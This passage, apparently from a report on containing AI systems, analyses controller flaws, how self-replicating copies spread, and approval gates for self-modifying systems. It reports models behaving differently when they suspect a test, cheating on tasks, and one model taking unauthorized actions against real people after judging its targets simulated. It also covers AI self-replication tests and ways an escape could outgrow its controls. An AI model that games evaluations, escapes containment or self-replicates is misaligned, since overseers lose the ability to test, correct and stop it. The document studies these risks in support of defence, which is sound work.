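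The risk also depends on where the system searches for flaws. A system that has to try its requests on the live controller leaves a record of refusals, and operators can shut the system down after the first few. But if it has a copy of the controller's code, it can look for defects without sending any requests.

A proof that covers all inputs shows that f(x) is 0 everywhere, so the sum is 0 whichever inputs the contained system chooses. The system can then cause a failure only by exploiting a wrong assumption in the proof. The earlier estimate for a proved controller used a 1 in 10 chance that a wrong assumption would cause a failure. If the contained system is good at finding wrong assumptions, that chance could approach 1, and the total risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is still within the budget for a single controller.

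### Ross Anderson's calculation

The best-known argument that searching favors the attacker comes from Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Its author was a computer scientist at Cambridge, and not the Anderson who described the reference monitor in 1972. He imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which shows itself once in a billion hours of testing. Together the bugs appear at a rate of

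1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 per 1,000 hours.

An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year therefore finds about one bug a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs in that time, which gives a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. But on these assumptions, 10 million hours would reveal only about 10,000 bugs, which lowers the chance to 1%. Finding 100,000 would take about 100 million hours. On either figure, the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug.

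Let N be the number of bugs and M the average number of hours needed to find any particular one. The attacker can use any bug, so finding one takes M/N hours on average. The defender has to find the same bug the attacker found, and the probability of having done so after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/M). An even chance takes 0.693M hours, which is 0.693N times as much work as the attacker does on average. For a million bugs, that is 693,000 times as much. If there is only one bug, the defender needs less time for an even chance of finding it than the attacker needs on average.

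The attacker's advantage thus comes entirely from the number of bugs. Anderson considered three things that might reduce it. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker can make up for this with just 100 helpers. A single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a large group of bugs at once. Or designers could make the security-critical part small enough for people to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers to other platforms. That objection is weaker for a controller that an AI company installs on its own machines, though the company's researchers may also resent restrictions that slow them down.

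### When defects are few

Suppose defenders search a program before anyone uses it and correct every defect they find. If they search for 5M hours, where M is the average number of hours needed to find a particular defect, each defect has an e^(−5), or 0.67%, chance of remaining.

| Defects at the start | Attacker's average time to find one, without the defenders' search | Expected defects after the defenders' search | Chance that at least one remains |
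|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | M/1,000,000 | 6,738 | Practically 100% |
| 10 | M/10 | 0.067 | 6.5% |
| 1 | M | 0.0067 | 0.67% |

For the controller that began with one defect, the search brings the risk within the 1% budget. With ten defects, the number expected at one per thousand lines, the defenders would need about 6.9 × M hours. A million defects would take only 18.4 × M hours. The effort needed to find every defect grows much more slowly than the number of defects, so the size of M, more than their number, protected Anderson's attacker. Nobody in 2001 could spend 18 billion hours testing Windows. If AI makes searching thousands of times easier, defenders of fairly large programs could come close to finding every defect.

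These figures assume that all defects are equally hard to find, but IBM's records showed that failure rates differed enormously between defects. A defect ten times harder to find than average has a 61% chance of surviving the defenders' 5M hours. A few such defects can decide the outcome, even in a small controller. The calculation also assumes that corrections introduce no new defects.

### Firefox with AI on the defenders' side

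The web browser Firefox has many millions of lines of code and runs programs from strangers' websites in a sandbox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the results of having AI models search the code. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed that April, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity.

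Mozilla's system prompts a model to find a bug in a given file and build a test case that demonstrates it. The test case matters because earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, produced too many false alarms. One of the bugs Mozilla made public was 15 years old and another was 20. Others were in code that fuzzing had covered extensively for years. These bugs must have caused failures very rarely in ordinary use, yet a directed search found them within months.

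Several of the bugs would have let a program out of the browser's sandbox. One was a gap in the code that checks data leaving a compartment for third-party libraries. That code does much the same job as the controller. But an attacker usually needs more than one bug to take over Firefox, because it has several layers of defense. Mozilla also doesn't test whether each bug would work in a real attack, so its count of high-severity bugs doesn't show how many escapes would work.

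The account contains good evidence for Anderson's second way out. After researchers reported several similar sandbox escapes, Mozilla changed the design so that all escapes of that kind would fail, instead of fixing each flaw separately. Its logs later showed many such attempts by the AI models, which the new design stopped.

Mozilla drew the opposite conclusion to Anderson's. "The defects are finite," it wrote in an announcement quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, and it expects defenders to be able to find them all. The numbers up to April don't yet support this. If the bugs were running out, repeated searches would find fewer and fewer, but Mozilla's monthly total was still rising steeply. Mozilla acknowledges that hidden bugs remain.

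Comparing two separate searches gives an estimate of how many bugs are left. If one search finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 24 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The searches have found 46 different bugs between them, so about four remain. If only six were the same, the estimated total would be 200, with 136 still to find. The method assumes the searches are independent. Two similar AI models probably find and miss many of the same bugs, which would make the estimate too low.

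Fixing bugs also takes longer than finding them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Anderson had joked that a vendor would start ignoring a defender who sent too many reports. The number of reports would be manageable for a 10,000-line controller, and the defenders can finish their search before the contained system starts. They can also have the newest model examine the controller that will later contain it, provided the model reports everything it finds.

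### When a system suspects a test

Unlike a pressure valve, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a factory, an AI model may behave differently when it detects clues that it is being tested. The p(x) that engineers measure would then differ from the p(x) in use.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, about its pre-release tests of recent models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

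A model can consider that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. But at this rate, only about 40 of 1,000 runs would show how the model behaves when it has not raised the question. If it misbehaved in none of those 40, we could say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such runs, whereas 1,000 runs without misbehavior would lower that limit to 0.3%. Even in some of the 40, the model may have recognized the test without writing that down.

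Anthropic examines models' internal activity for signs that they suspect a test without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. This gap is serious because the 43% could reflect many small adjustments or a model that behaves quite differently outside tests.

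In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an engineer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in the prompt would have underestimated how often it cheats without the line by a factor of about five.

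Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of the AISI security test mentioned earlier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence of a problem even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

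Newer models did better in this situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may disappear there if it depends on recognizing a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models could tell tests from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research.

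The practical danger in testing a controller is mistaking an uneventful test for evidence that it works. If the contained system never tries to escape during a 1,000-hour test, the controller's clean record doesn't show how well it would withstand an attempt. Engineers get better evidence by instructing a model to attack the controller, much as Mozilla had a model attack Firefox. Even then, the controller will look stronger than it is if the model holds back.

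### When a more capable successor arrives

Even a model that tries as hard as it can reveals only the defects it is able to find. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (March 2026) reported what Claude Opus 4.6 had found for Mozilla. Within weeks, its successor there, Mythos Preview, had found 271. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mozilla had also improved its tools and searched more widely. Still, it would have been badly wrong to assume that the first 22 flaws were most of those present.

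The same thing has happened with attacks on whole networks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

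Tests on real software and hardware show a less abrupt change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier. That is somewhat reassuring about the most difficult targets, but it doesn't show how long models will keep failing on them.

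AI companies still have to rely partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses this experience as one of several arguments that its newer models are unlikely to have severe hidden problems. It also lists weaknesses in this reasoning, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

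If the contained system searches for flaws, Littlewood's count of failure-free hours should also restart whenever a more capable model replaces the old one, even if the controller's code has not changed. Suppose a company changes models every three months. After three months without a failure, the formula for an observer who knows nothing beyond the record gives only a 2.4% chance that the controller will run for another ten years without failing. That formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is hard to defend if each new model is better at finding flaws than the last.

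## What changes when the contained system can copy itself?

A company might let an AI agent start copies of itself to share a large job. Each copy needs its own controller, so more copies mean more controllers that could fail. Deleting an escaped copy may no longer undo the escape, because that copy may already have made others.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose the number of copies doubles every generation, and let p be the chance that one copy's controller fails during one generation. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ copies. Adding up all the generations, the controllers have had

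1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

chances to fail. The expected number of failures is p times this total. As with the 10,000 sites, the chance of at least one failure can't be higher than the expected number, so keeping that number below 0.01 keeps the risk within the 1% budget.

| Doublings | Copies running | Chances to fail so far | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
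| 20 | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Better engineering delays failure only briefly under this growth. If a generation lasts a day, a controller that meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour has p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The expected number of failures passes 0.01 at the 18th doubling and 1 at the 25th. A controller a thousand times more reliable would pass 0.01 at the 28th doubling, only ten days later.

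Nobody could run a trillion copies of a large AI model today, because there are far fewer computers than that. A million copies is more plausible and takes only 20 doublings. If the number doubled daily, each controller's failure rate would have to be no more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, five times stricter than the aviation target.

### Failures that the copies share

The table is right if controllers fail independently, for example because a component burns out. But identical controllers share every defect, so a million copies of an agent may all stay contained or all get out.

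In that case the expected number of failures is a misleading measure. If there is a 0.5% chance of a defect that lets all million copies escape, the expected number of escapes is 5,000, but the chance that anything escapes is still 0.5%. Let c be the chance of such a shared defect and N the number of chances to fail separately. The chance of at least one failure is then at most

c + N × p.

Copying multiplies only the second term. For the earlier proved controller, c might be 1 in 1,000 if the agents are good at finding wrong assumptions. That leaves 0.9% for separate failures, so p could be no higher than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ after forty doublings. Hardware at the strictest safety integrity level may fail once in a billion hours, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per day, which is about six million times too often. With two independent devices of that quality, both would have to fail on the same day, which has a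 probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Redundancy can therefore cope with random hardware faults even at this scale, but it helps much less against wrong settings, because people tend to repeat the same mistake on both devices.

Giving the copies different controllers can raise the chance that at least one copy escapes. If ten designs each have a 0.1% chance of an exploitable defect, the chance that at least one has such a defect is about 1%. Fewer copies would escape at once, but that helps only if people can recover from a small escape. A thousand copies can also divide up the search for flaws and find in an hour what would take one copy a thousand hours.

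### When an escape dies out

Whether people can recover depends mostly on R, the average number of further copies an escaped copy makes before somebody deletes it. Mathematicians model this kind of growth as a *branching process*, in which each individual independently leaves a random number of successors. One escaped copy leads on average to R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. If R is below 1, the total number of escaped copies averages 1/(1 − R), and the outbreak always ends. If R is above 1, the outbreak may still end early by luck, but otherwise it keeps growing for as long as R stays above 1.

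In a simple version, defenders delete a copy before it can reproduce with probability d, and otherwise two new copies take its place. Then R = 2(1 − d). Let q be the chance that a copy's whole line eventually dies out. Either defenders delete the copy in time, or the lines of both its successors have to die out, so

q = d + (1 − d) × q².

The solutions are 1 and d/(1 − d), and the smaller of the two is the true probability.

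| Chance of deletion before copying | R | Chance that the line dies out | Average total of escaped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100% | Infinite |
| 40% | 1.2 | 67% | Infinite |
| 10% | 1.8 | 11% | Infinite |

The second row looks contradictory. Every outbreak ends, but a few get so large before they do that the average has no limit.

Below the threshold, a controller doesn't have to be perfect. If it lets one copy out a year and R is 0.8, about five copies escape a year in total. Operators could accept that if a copy can't do anything irreversible before they delete it. Above the threshold, containment depends on every escape happening to die out. With R at 1.2, a single escape has a 67% chance of dying out, but the chance that ten separate escapes all die out is under 2%.

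R can change after the system escapes. It falls when defenders repair the flaw that the copies use, or when the copies run out of suitable machines. It can rise if the copies learn from one another. The model leaves out this possibility by assuming that the copies act independently.

### Two worms that outgrew their limits

The first programs called worms ran at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto on more than 100 networked computers. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes them as useful programs that spread over several idle machines. A machine joined only if its own software reported that it was idle and accepted a request to restart with the worm's program.

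Each machine ran one segment of the worm, and every segment stored the number of machines the worm was supposed to have. The segments kept sending each other status reports. When one had sent no report for some time, the others treated it as failed and looked for another machine to run a replacement.

One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted on its way between machines. Each new segment crashed as soon as it started, so the worm was still one segment short and kept trying to start another on a new machine. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a network message that every segment obeyed. It stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building were down.

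The worm's rule treated a missing report as a missing copy, so even a healthy worm could grow. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a network and someone disconnected the middle, each segment would replace the other with a new copy, leaving four segments once the connection was restored. Shoch and Hupp made the worms exchange more information and had a segment shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a separate program that watched the network and could restrict or stop any worm that grew too large. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly, one of them for more than a month. This record is encouraging, but the machines were cooperating and nobody was trying to make the worms misbehave.

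Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet on November 2, 1988. He wanted it to spread widely without being noticed, so he needed to limit the number of copies on each computer. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally did not add another if the reply was yes. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by faking a yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that reply.

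Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. By the court's account, the worm made an extra copy of itself one in every seven times it reached a computer that was already infected. If each copy reached more than seven infected computers during its life, it left more than one extra copy, so the number of copies kept growing even when there were no new computers to infect. Morris expected copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, but that typically happened only once every week or two. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* mentions a machine at the University of Chicago that logged over 225 attempts in less than eight hours. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rate would have produced about 32 extra copies.

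Spafford's analysis of the program describes a slightly different mechanism. Copies on the same computer looked for each other, and one of each pair was supposed to quit. But that copy quit only after a long delay, the check could fail on busy machines, and one copy in seven never checked. Spafford thought these "immortal" copies were probably the main reason computers became overloaded. In both accounts, Morris deliberately weakened the limit so that other people couldn't use it to stop the worm.

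Robert Morris could not stop his worm by sending it a message, as the Xerox researchers had done with theirs. A friend at Harvard anonymously sent instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so overloaded that the instructions took well over 24 hours to spread.

### Limits that don't depend on the copy's own code

Both worms carried their limits inside the copies. Researchers who wanted to build self-replicating molecular machines faced the same problem, and some looked for limits that would still hold if a copy was faulty. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the safeguards in guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, drew up in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines rule out any artificial replicator that could reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

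One of the safeguards is to program an expiry date into each device. A similar one is a *generation counter*. The original carries a number g and passes g − 1 to each of its copies, which do the same with their own number, and a copy that receives zero cannot reproduce. If every device makes two copies, a counter of 10 allows 2,047 devices in total, including the original. But the counter limits only the number of generations, so if every device makes a hundred copies, a counter of 3 already allows about a million. A quota limits the total directly. An original with permission for 1,000 copies subtracts the ones it makes and divides the rest of its quota among them, so the total can never exceed 1,000 as long as every copy obeys the rule.

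A counter fails if a single copy loses it, because that copy's descendants will soon outnumber all the others. To prevent this, the Foresight guidelines propose encrypting a device's instructions so that any copying error scrambles them completely. A damaged copy then does nothing, whereas the damaged copies at Xerox kept crashing machines. Encryption protects against accidents, but not against a system that can decrypt its own instructions and change the counter.

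As another safeguard, the guidelines suggest making the device unable to work without an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. The device's owners can then limit the number of copies by controlling the supply, even if every copy's code is faulty.

The third approach leaves the instructions out of the copies. In what Freitas and Merkle call the *broadcast architecture*, a central computer transmits instructions to a large number of simple machines, which carry out each step as they receive it. Freitas and Merkle credit the idea in this form to Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. They consider the design "inherently safe" because a machine that no longer receives the signal can't do anything. This reverses the rule that failed at Xerox, where silence caused the worm to make another copy.

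| Limit | Where it is kept | If a copy's code is faulty | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation counter or quota | In each copy | The limit may disappear | One copy that changes or ignores the number |
| Scarce input | In the supply | The limit holds | A substitute, or a leak from the supply |
| Broadcast instructions | In a central computer | The limit holds | A copy that obtains its own instructions |

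Many AI agents already have something like a broadcast architecture. The agent's program runs on a customer's machine, while the model that directs it stays in the AI company's data center. If the company cuts the connection, every copy of the agent stops. The central computer is part of the trusted computing base, but there is only one to protect, however many copies of the agent there are.

It is harder to make software depend on something scarce. An AI company could encrypt a model so that it runs only on chips that hold a secret key, but anyone who obtains the key can copy it for free, which is not true of a rare chemical. Large models need expensive hardware, but that protection weakens as smaller models become more capable.

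A later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), recommends layering several of these controls and points out that manufacturing doesn't require autonomous replicators. It also concedes that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" can get around most built-in controls. That warning was about terrorists who redesign a device, but an AI system might redesign itself.

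### Bacteria as a measured case

Molecular replicators of this kind remain hypothetical, but biologists can measure how well dependence on a scarce input contains engineered bacteria. They modify the cells to need a particular nutrient, put a known number in an environment without it, and count how many grow. The share that grows is the escape frequency.

A liter of dense culture holds around 10¹² cells, about as many as forty doublings produce from one cell. If one cell in 100 million has a mutation that lets it live without the nutrient, the liter contains about 10,000 escapees. To bring the expected number down to 0.01, the frequency would have to fall to one cell in 10¹⁴. Biologists could aim for that by making the cells depend on two nutrients. If each dependence fails independently in one cell in 100 million, both fail in one cell in 10¹⁶. Multiplying the two frequencies is wrong if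 one change defeats both dependences, for instance if the cells find both nutrients in their surroundings.

Bacteria copy themselves so easily that frequencies this low can be tested. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, seeing no growth among 3 × 10¹⁴ cells gives 95% confidence that the frequency is below 10⁻¹⁴. That takes about 300 liters of culture, while one machine would have to run for 342,000 years without failure to give the same confidence that it meets the aviation target.

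The same arithmetic applies to AI, but tests don't provide the same evidence. Mutations are random, so cells in a tank try much the same changes as cells that get out. An AI system can look for a substitute on purpose, and it may act differently in a test. Bacteria also evolve, which is why Freitas and Merkle want artificial replicators to be incapable of "natural evolution". It would be easier to build a molecular machine that can't change than to keep an AI agent from changing, because the agent is useful for its ability to learn and rewrite code.

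### What tests of AI replication show

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the broadest picture up to late 2025. Models' success rates in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks, and the institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, tests the separate skills a model would need to replicate, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's parameters, and keeping the copy running. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining resources but struggled to install copies and maintain access to the machines. The institute warns that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, since it would still have to put all the steps together.

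*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the research group Palisade in May 2026, describes a test in which an agent had to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model, which could then do the same to another machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, copied itself in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both installed copies of Qwen rather than of themselves. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed to the speed of the change. A year earlier, the best results had been 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's.

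Using Qwen weakens the broadcast defense because an AI company can cut off an agent that depends on its data center, but not a freely available model that the agent has installed elsewhere. In this experiment, however, the copy was less capable than the original. Once Opus has made the first copy, Qwen's success rate determines whether the chain continues. For R to exceed 1, each copy must make slightly more than three attempts on average if 33% of attempts succeed, or 17 if 6% do.

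Real attempts would succeed less often because the researchers used deliberately vulnerable computers. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that real networks often have monitoring and tools that block attacks. But software needs few resources to make each attempt. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, a copy would pass the threshold if it could make more than a thousand attempts before anyone removed it.

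In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), adds that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

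Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Small models that copy their own parameters from device to device could follow soon after. This forecast is an extrapolation, and a model that succeeds in a simplified test may still fail on real devices. If the forecast is right, the need for expensive hardware will no longer limit the number of copies, and there will be no central point from which to shut them off.

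Zhou and Freeman think such a replicator would probably spread slowly, doubling over a period of days. If it doubles every three days when nobody interferes, each copy makes a new one about every 4.3 days on average. R then stays below 1 only if the average copy survives for less than 4.3 days, and few people check their television box that often.

ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". Securing only some devices can be enough to stop an outbreak. If copies pick their targets at random and a share h of devices is secure, R falls to R × (1 − h). An outbreak with R = 1.2 would die out if more than about 17% of devices were secure, and one with R = 3 if more than two-thirds were. The necessary share would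 be higher for an AI replicator that can work out how to use unfamiliar devices, because it may get into some that their owners believe are secure.

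## What changes when the contained system can rewrite itself?

A self-improving system may be a different program next month from the one engineers examined today. They may then have to examine its controller again, depending on what the system can change.

### Where the controller sits

Suppose the program in the running example runs on seL4 and can rewrite its own code, but has no permission to write to the kernel's memory. The seL4 proof already covers any change the program makes to the memory it may write to, which can include its own code. Nobody has to redo the proof, however many times the program rewrites itself. A more capable version might find a wrong assumption behind the proof that earlier versions missed, but the rewriting adds no new assumptions.

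The situation is different if the system can change something that the proof depends on.

| What the system can change | Effect on the controller's proof | What engineers need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code and parameters | None | Nothing |
| The controller's settings | The theorem may no longer describe the installation | Check the new settings |
| The controller's code | The proof covers only the old version | Prove the new version |
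| The compiler or proof checker | Later versions and proofs become doubtful | Establish that the new tool is correct |
| The processor or its microcode | The assumption about hardware may be false | Examine the hardware again |

A company can accidentally give a system the power to rewrite itself. For example, it might ask an AI agent to keep its machines up to date. The agent could then install a new operating system that accepts a kind of connection request the controller doesn't block.

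The safest arrangement is to keep the controller, its tools and its hardware out of the system's reach. Russell and colleagues suggest building AI systems on verified foundations. They add that if containing AI systems in general proves too hard, it may work better to design a particular system and its container together. But strict separation prevents a company from using its newest model to find and repair the controller's defects, and that model may be the best tool available for doing so. The company may therefore let the system propose changes to its controller and have someone outside approve them.

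### Approving one change after another

Suppose each approval has a probability ε of letting through a change that breaks containment, given that all the earlier approvals were right. The chance of approving n changes without such a mistake is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the chance of a bad approval per change, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad approval in 1,000 changes is 63%. To keep that total risk at 1%, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

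As with failure rates over unlimited time, no constant ε above zero is low enough for an unlimited number of changes. The approvals would have to become more reliable as changes accumulate, and error probabilities that shrink toward zero may still not shrink fast enough. If each is below 1, the chance of never making a mistake stays above zero exactly when their sum is finite.

| Chance of error at the nth change | Sum of all the chances | No error in 1,000 changes | No error ever |
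|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Infinite | 37% | 0% |
| 1/(n + 1) | Infinite | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 0.64 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.00608/n² | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |

The last row meets the 1% budget, but it requires the error probability to fall to about 6 in a billion by the 1,000th change. Showing by testing that an approval process is that reliable would take about 500 million cases without a mistake.

The figures get worse if the system can try again after a refusal. If each variant of a bad change has a 0.1% chance of passing and the process judges each one independently, a system that submits 1,000 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

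### Gates that score and gates that prove

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether any approval process, or "gate", can keep the total risk finite and still accept an unlimited number of improvements. The second condition rules out a gate that rejects everything. The answer depends on how the gate decides which changes to accept.

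One kind of gate is a *classifier*. It calculates a few features of each proposed change and accepts the change if they look safe. If safe and unsafe changes can have the same features, a stricter threshold excludes both. Let δ be the chance that the classifier accepts an unsafe change and t the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens uses a standard inequality,

t ≤ C × δ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. For example, if the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, then t can be no more than 2.72 × δ^(2/3). Under the error limits in the last row of the table above, these upper limits on t add up to only 0.33 over all future changes. Even if every proposed change were safe, the classifier would on average accept less than one of them, ever.

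Scrivens proves that the total is finite whenever the allowed error falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided that the overlap meets a technical condition. There are exceptions for errors that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). A second theorem therefore covers a fixed number of changes, N, with a total error allowance of B. For bell curves separated by Δ standard deviations, the best possible classifier accepts on average

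N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

safe changes, if all N are safe. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

For a million changes with B = 1 and Δ = 1, the formula gives 87. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. The second figure rests on the assumption that the gate can prove half of all safe changes safe. The allowance of B = 1 is also very generous, since the classifier would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change if all million were unsafe. Other values give quite different results.

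| Distance between safe and unsafe changes, in standard deviations | Safe changes accepted per million, B = 1 | Safe changes accepted per million, B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 2 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 597,000 | 270,000 |

With the running example's 1% budget, the classifier in the top row accepts only two safe changes in a million. A classifier with much better features could match the proving gate over a million changes but would eventually fall behind. Scrivens reports measured separations below 0.1 in three systems, and at that level a classifier would accept even fewer safe changes than the one in the top row.

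The paper's proving gate only has to measure the size of a change to a robot's control program. Suppose engineers have verified that the program keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a defined set of situations, and have proved that changing the program's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Then every change smaller than m/L is safe in those situations.

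Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added parameters. All 50 changes inside the limit were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 outside it, which the gate would have refused. "Safe" meant only that a measure of the model's error in predicting text stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L from trial changes and multiplied the estimate by five as a margin for error, so the GPT-2 result is not a full proof.

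The limit is a maximum distance from the original, so all 500,000 accepted versions would have to stay close to it. That number doesn't measure how much the system improves. For a model with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proved limit allows about two training steps before engineers would have to verify a new starting point.

This gate is itself a rule that accepts some changes and refuses others. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change is that close to the original, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. The theorem wouldn't apply to a classifier that measured the same distance either. The important difference is whether a gate uses facts that rule out danger or facts that only make it unlikely. Proof is the most dependable way to establish facts that rule it out.

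This is a theoretical model by a single author. It assumes that parameters change continuously, so it may not apply to a system that edits its source code. It also assumes that "safe" has been defined correctly. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to rely on scores alone for a long series of changes.

### Changes that come with a proof

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, a method that lets a computer safely accept code from an untrusted source.

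1. The owner of the receiving computer publishes a safety policy. It states what the code may do and which axioms and rules a proof may use.
2. The supplier sends the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving computer works out from the code exactly which statement needs a proof, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one.
4. A proof checker compares every step of the proof with the axioms and rules. The computer runs the code only if all the steps are valid.

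The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the code or why, so this method suits a system that rewrites itself. If someone alters the code on the way, the checker will reject it unless the proof also shows that the altered version is safe. Submitting 1,000 variants of an unsafe change doesn't help, because a sound checker rejects them all. Finding a proof can take far longer than checking it, but AI has made proofs much easier to find.

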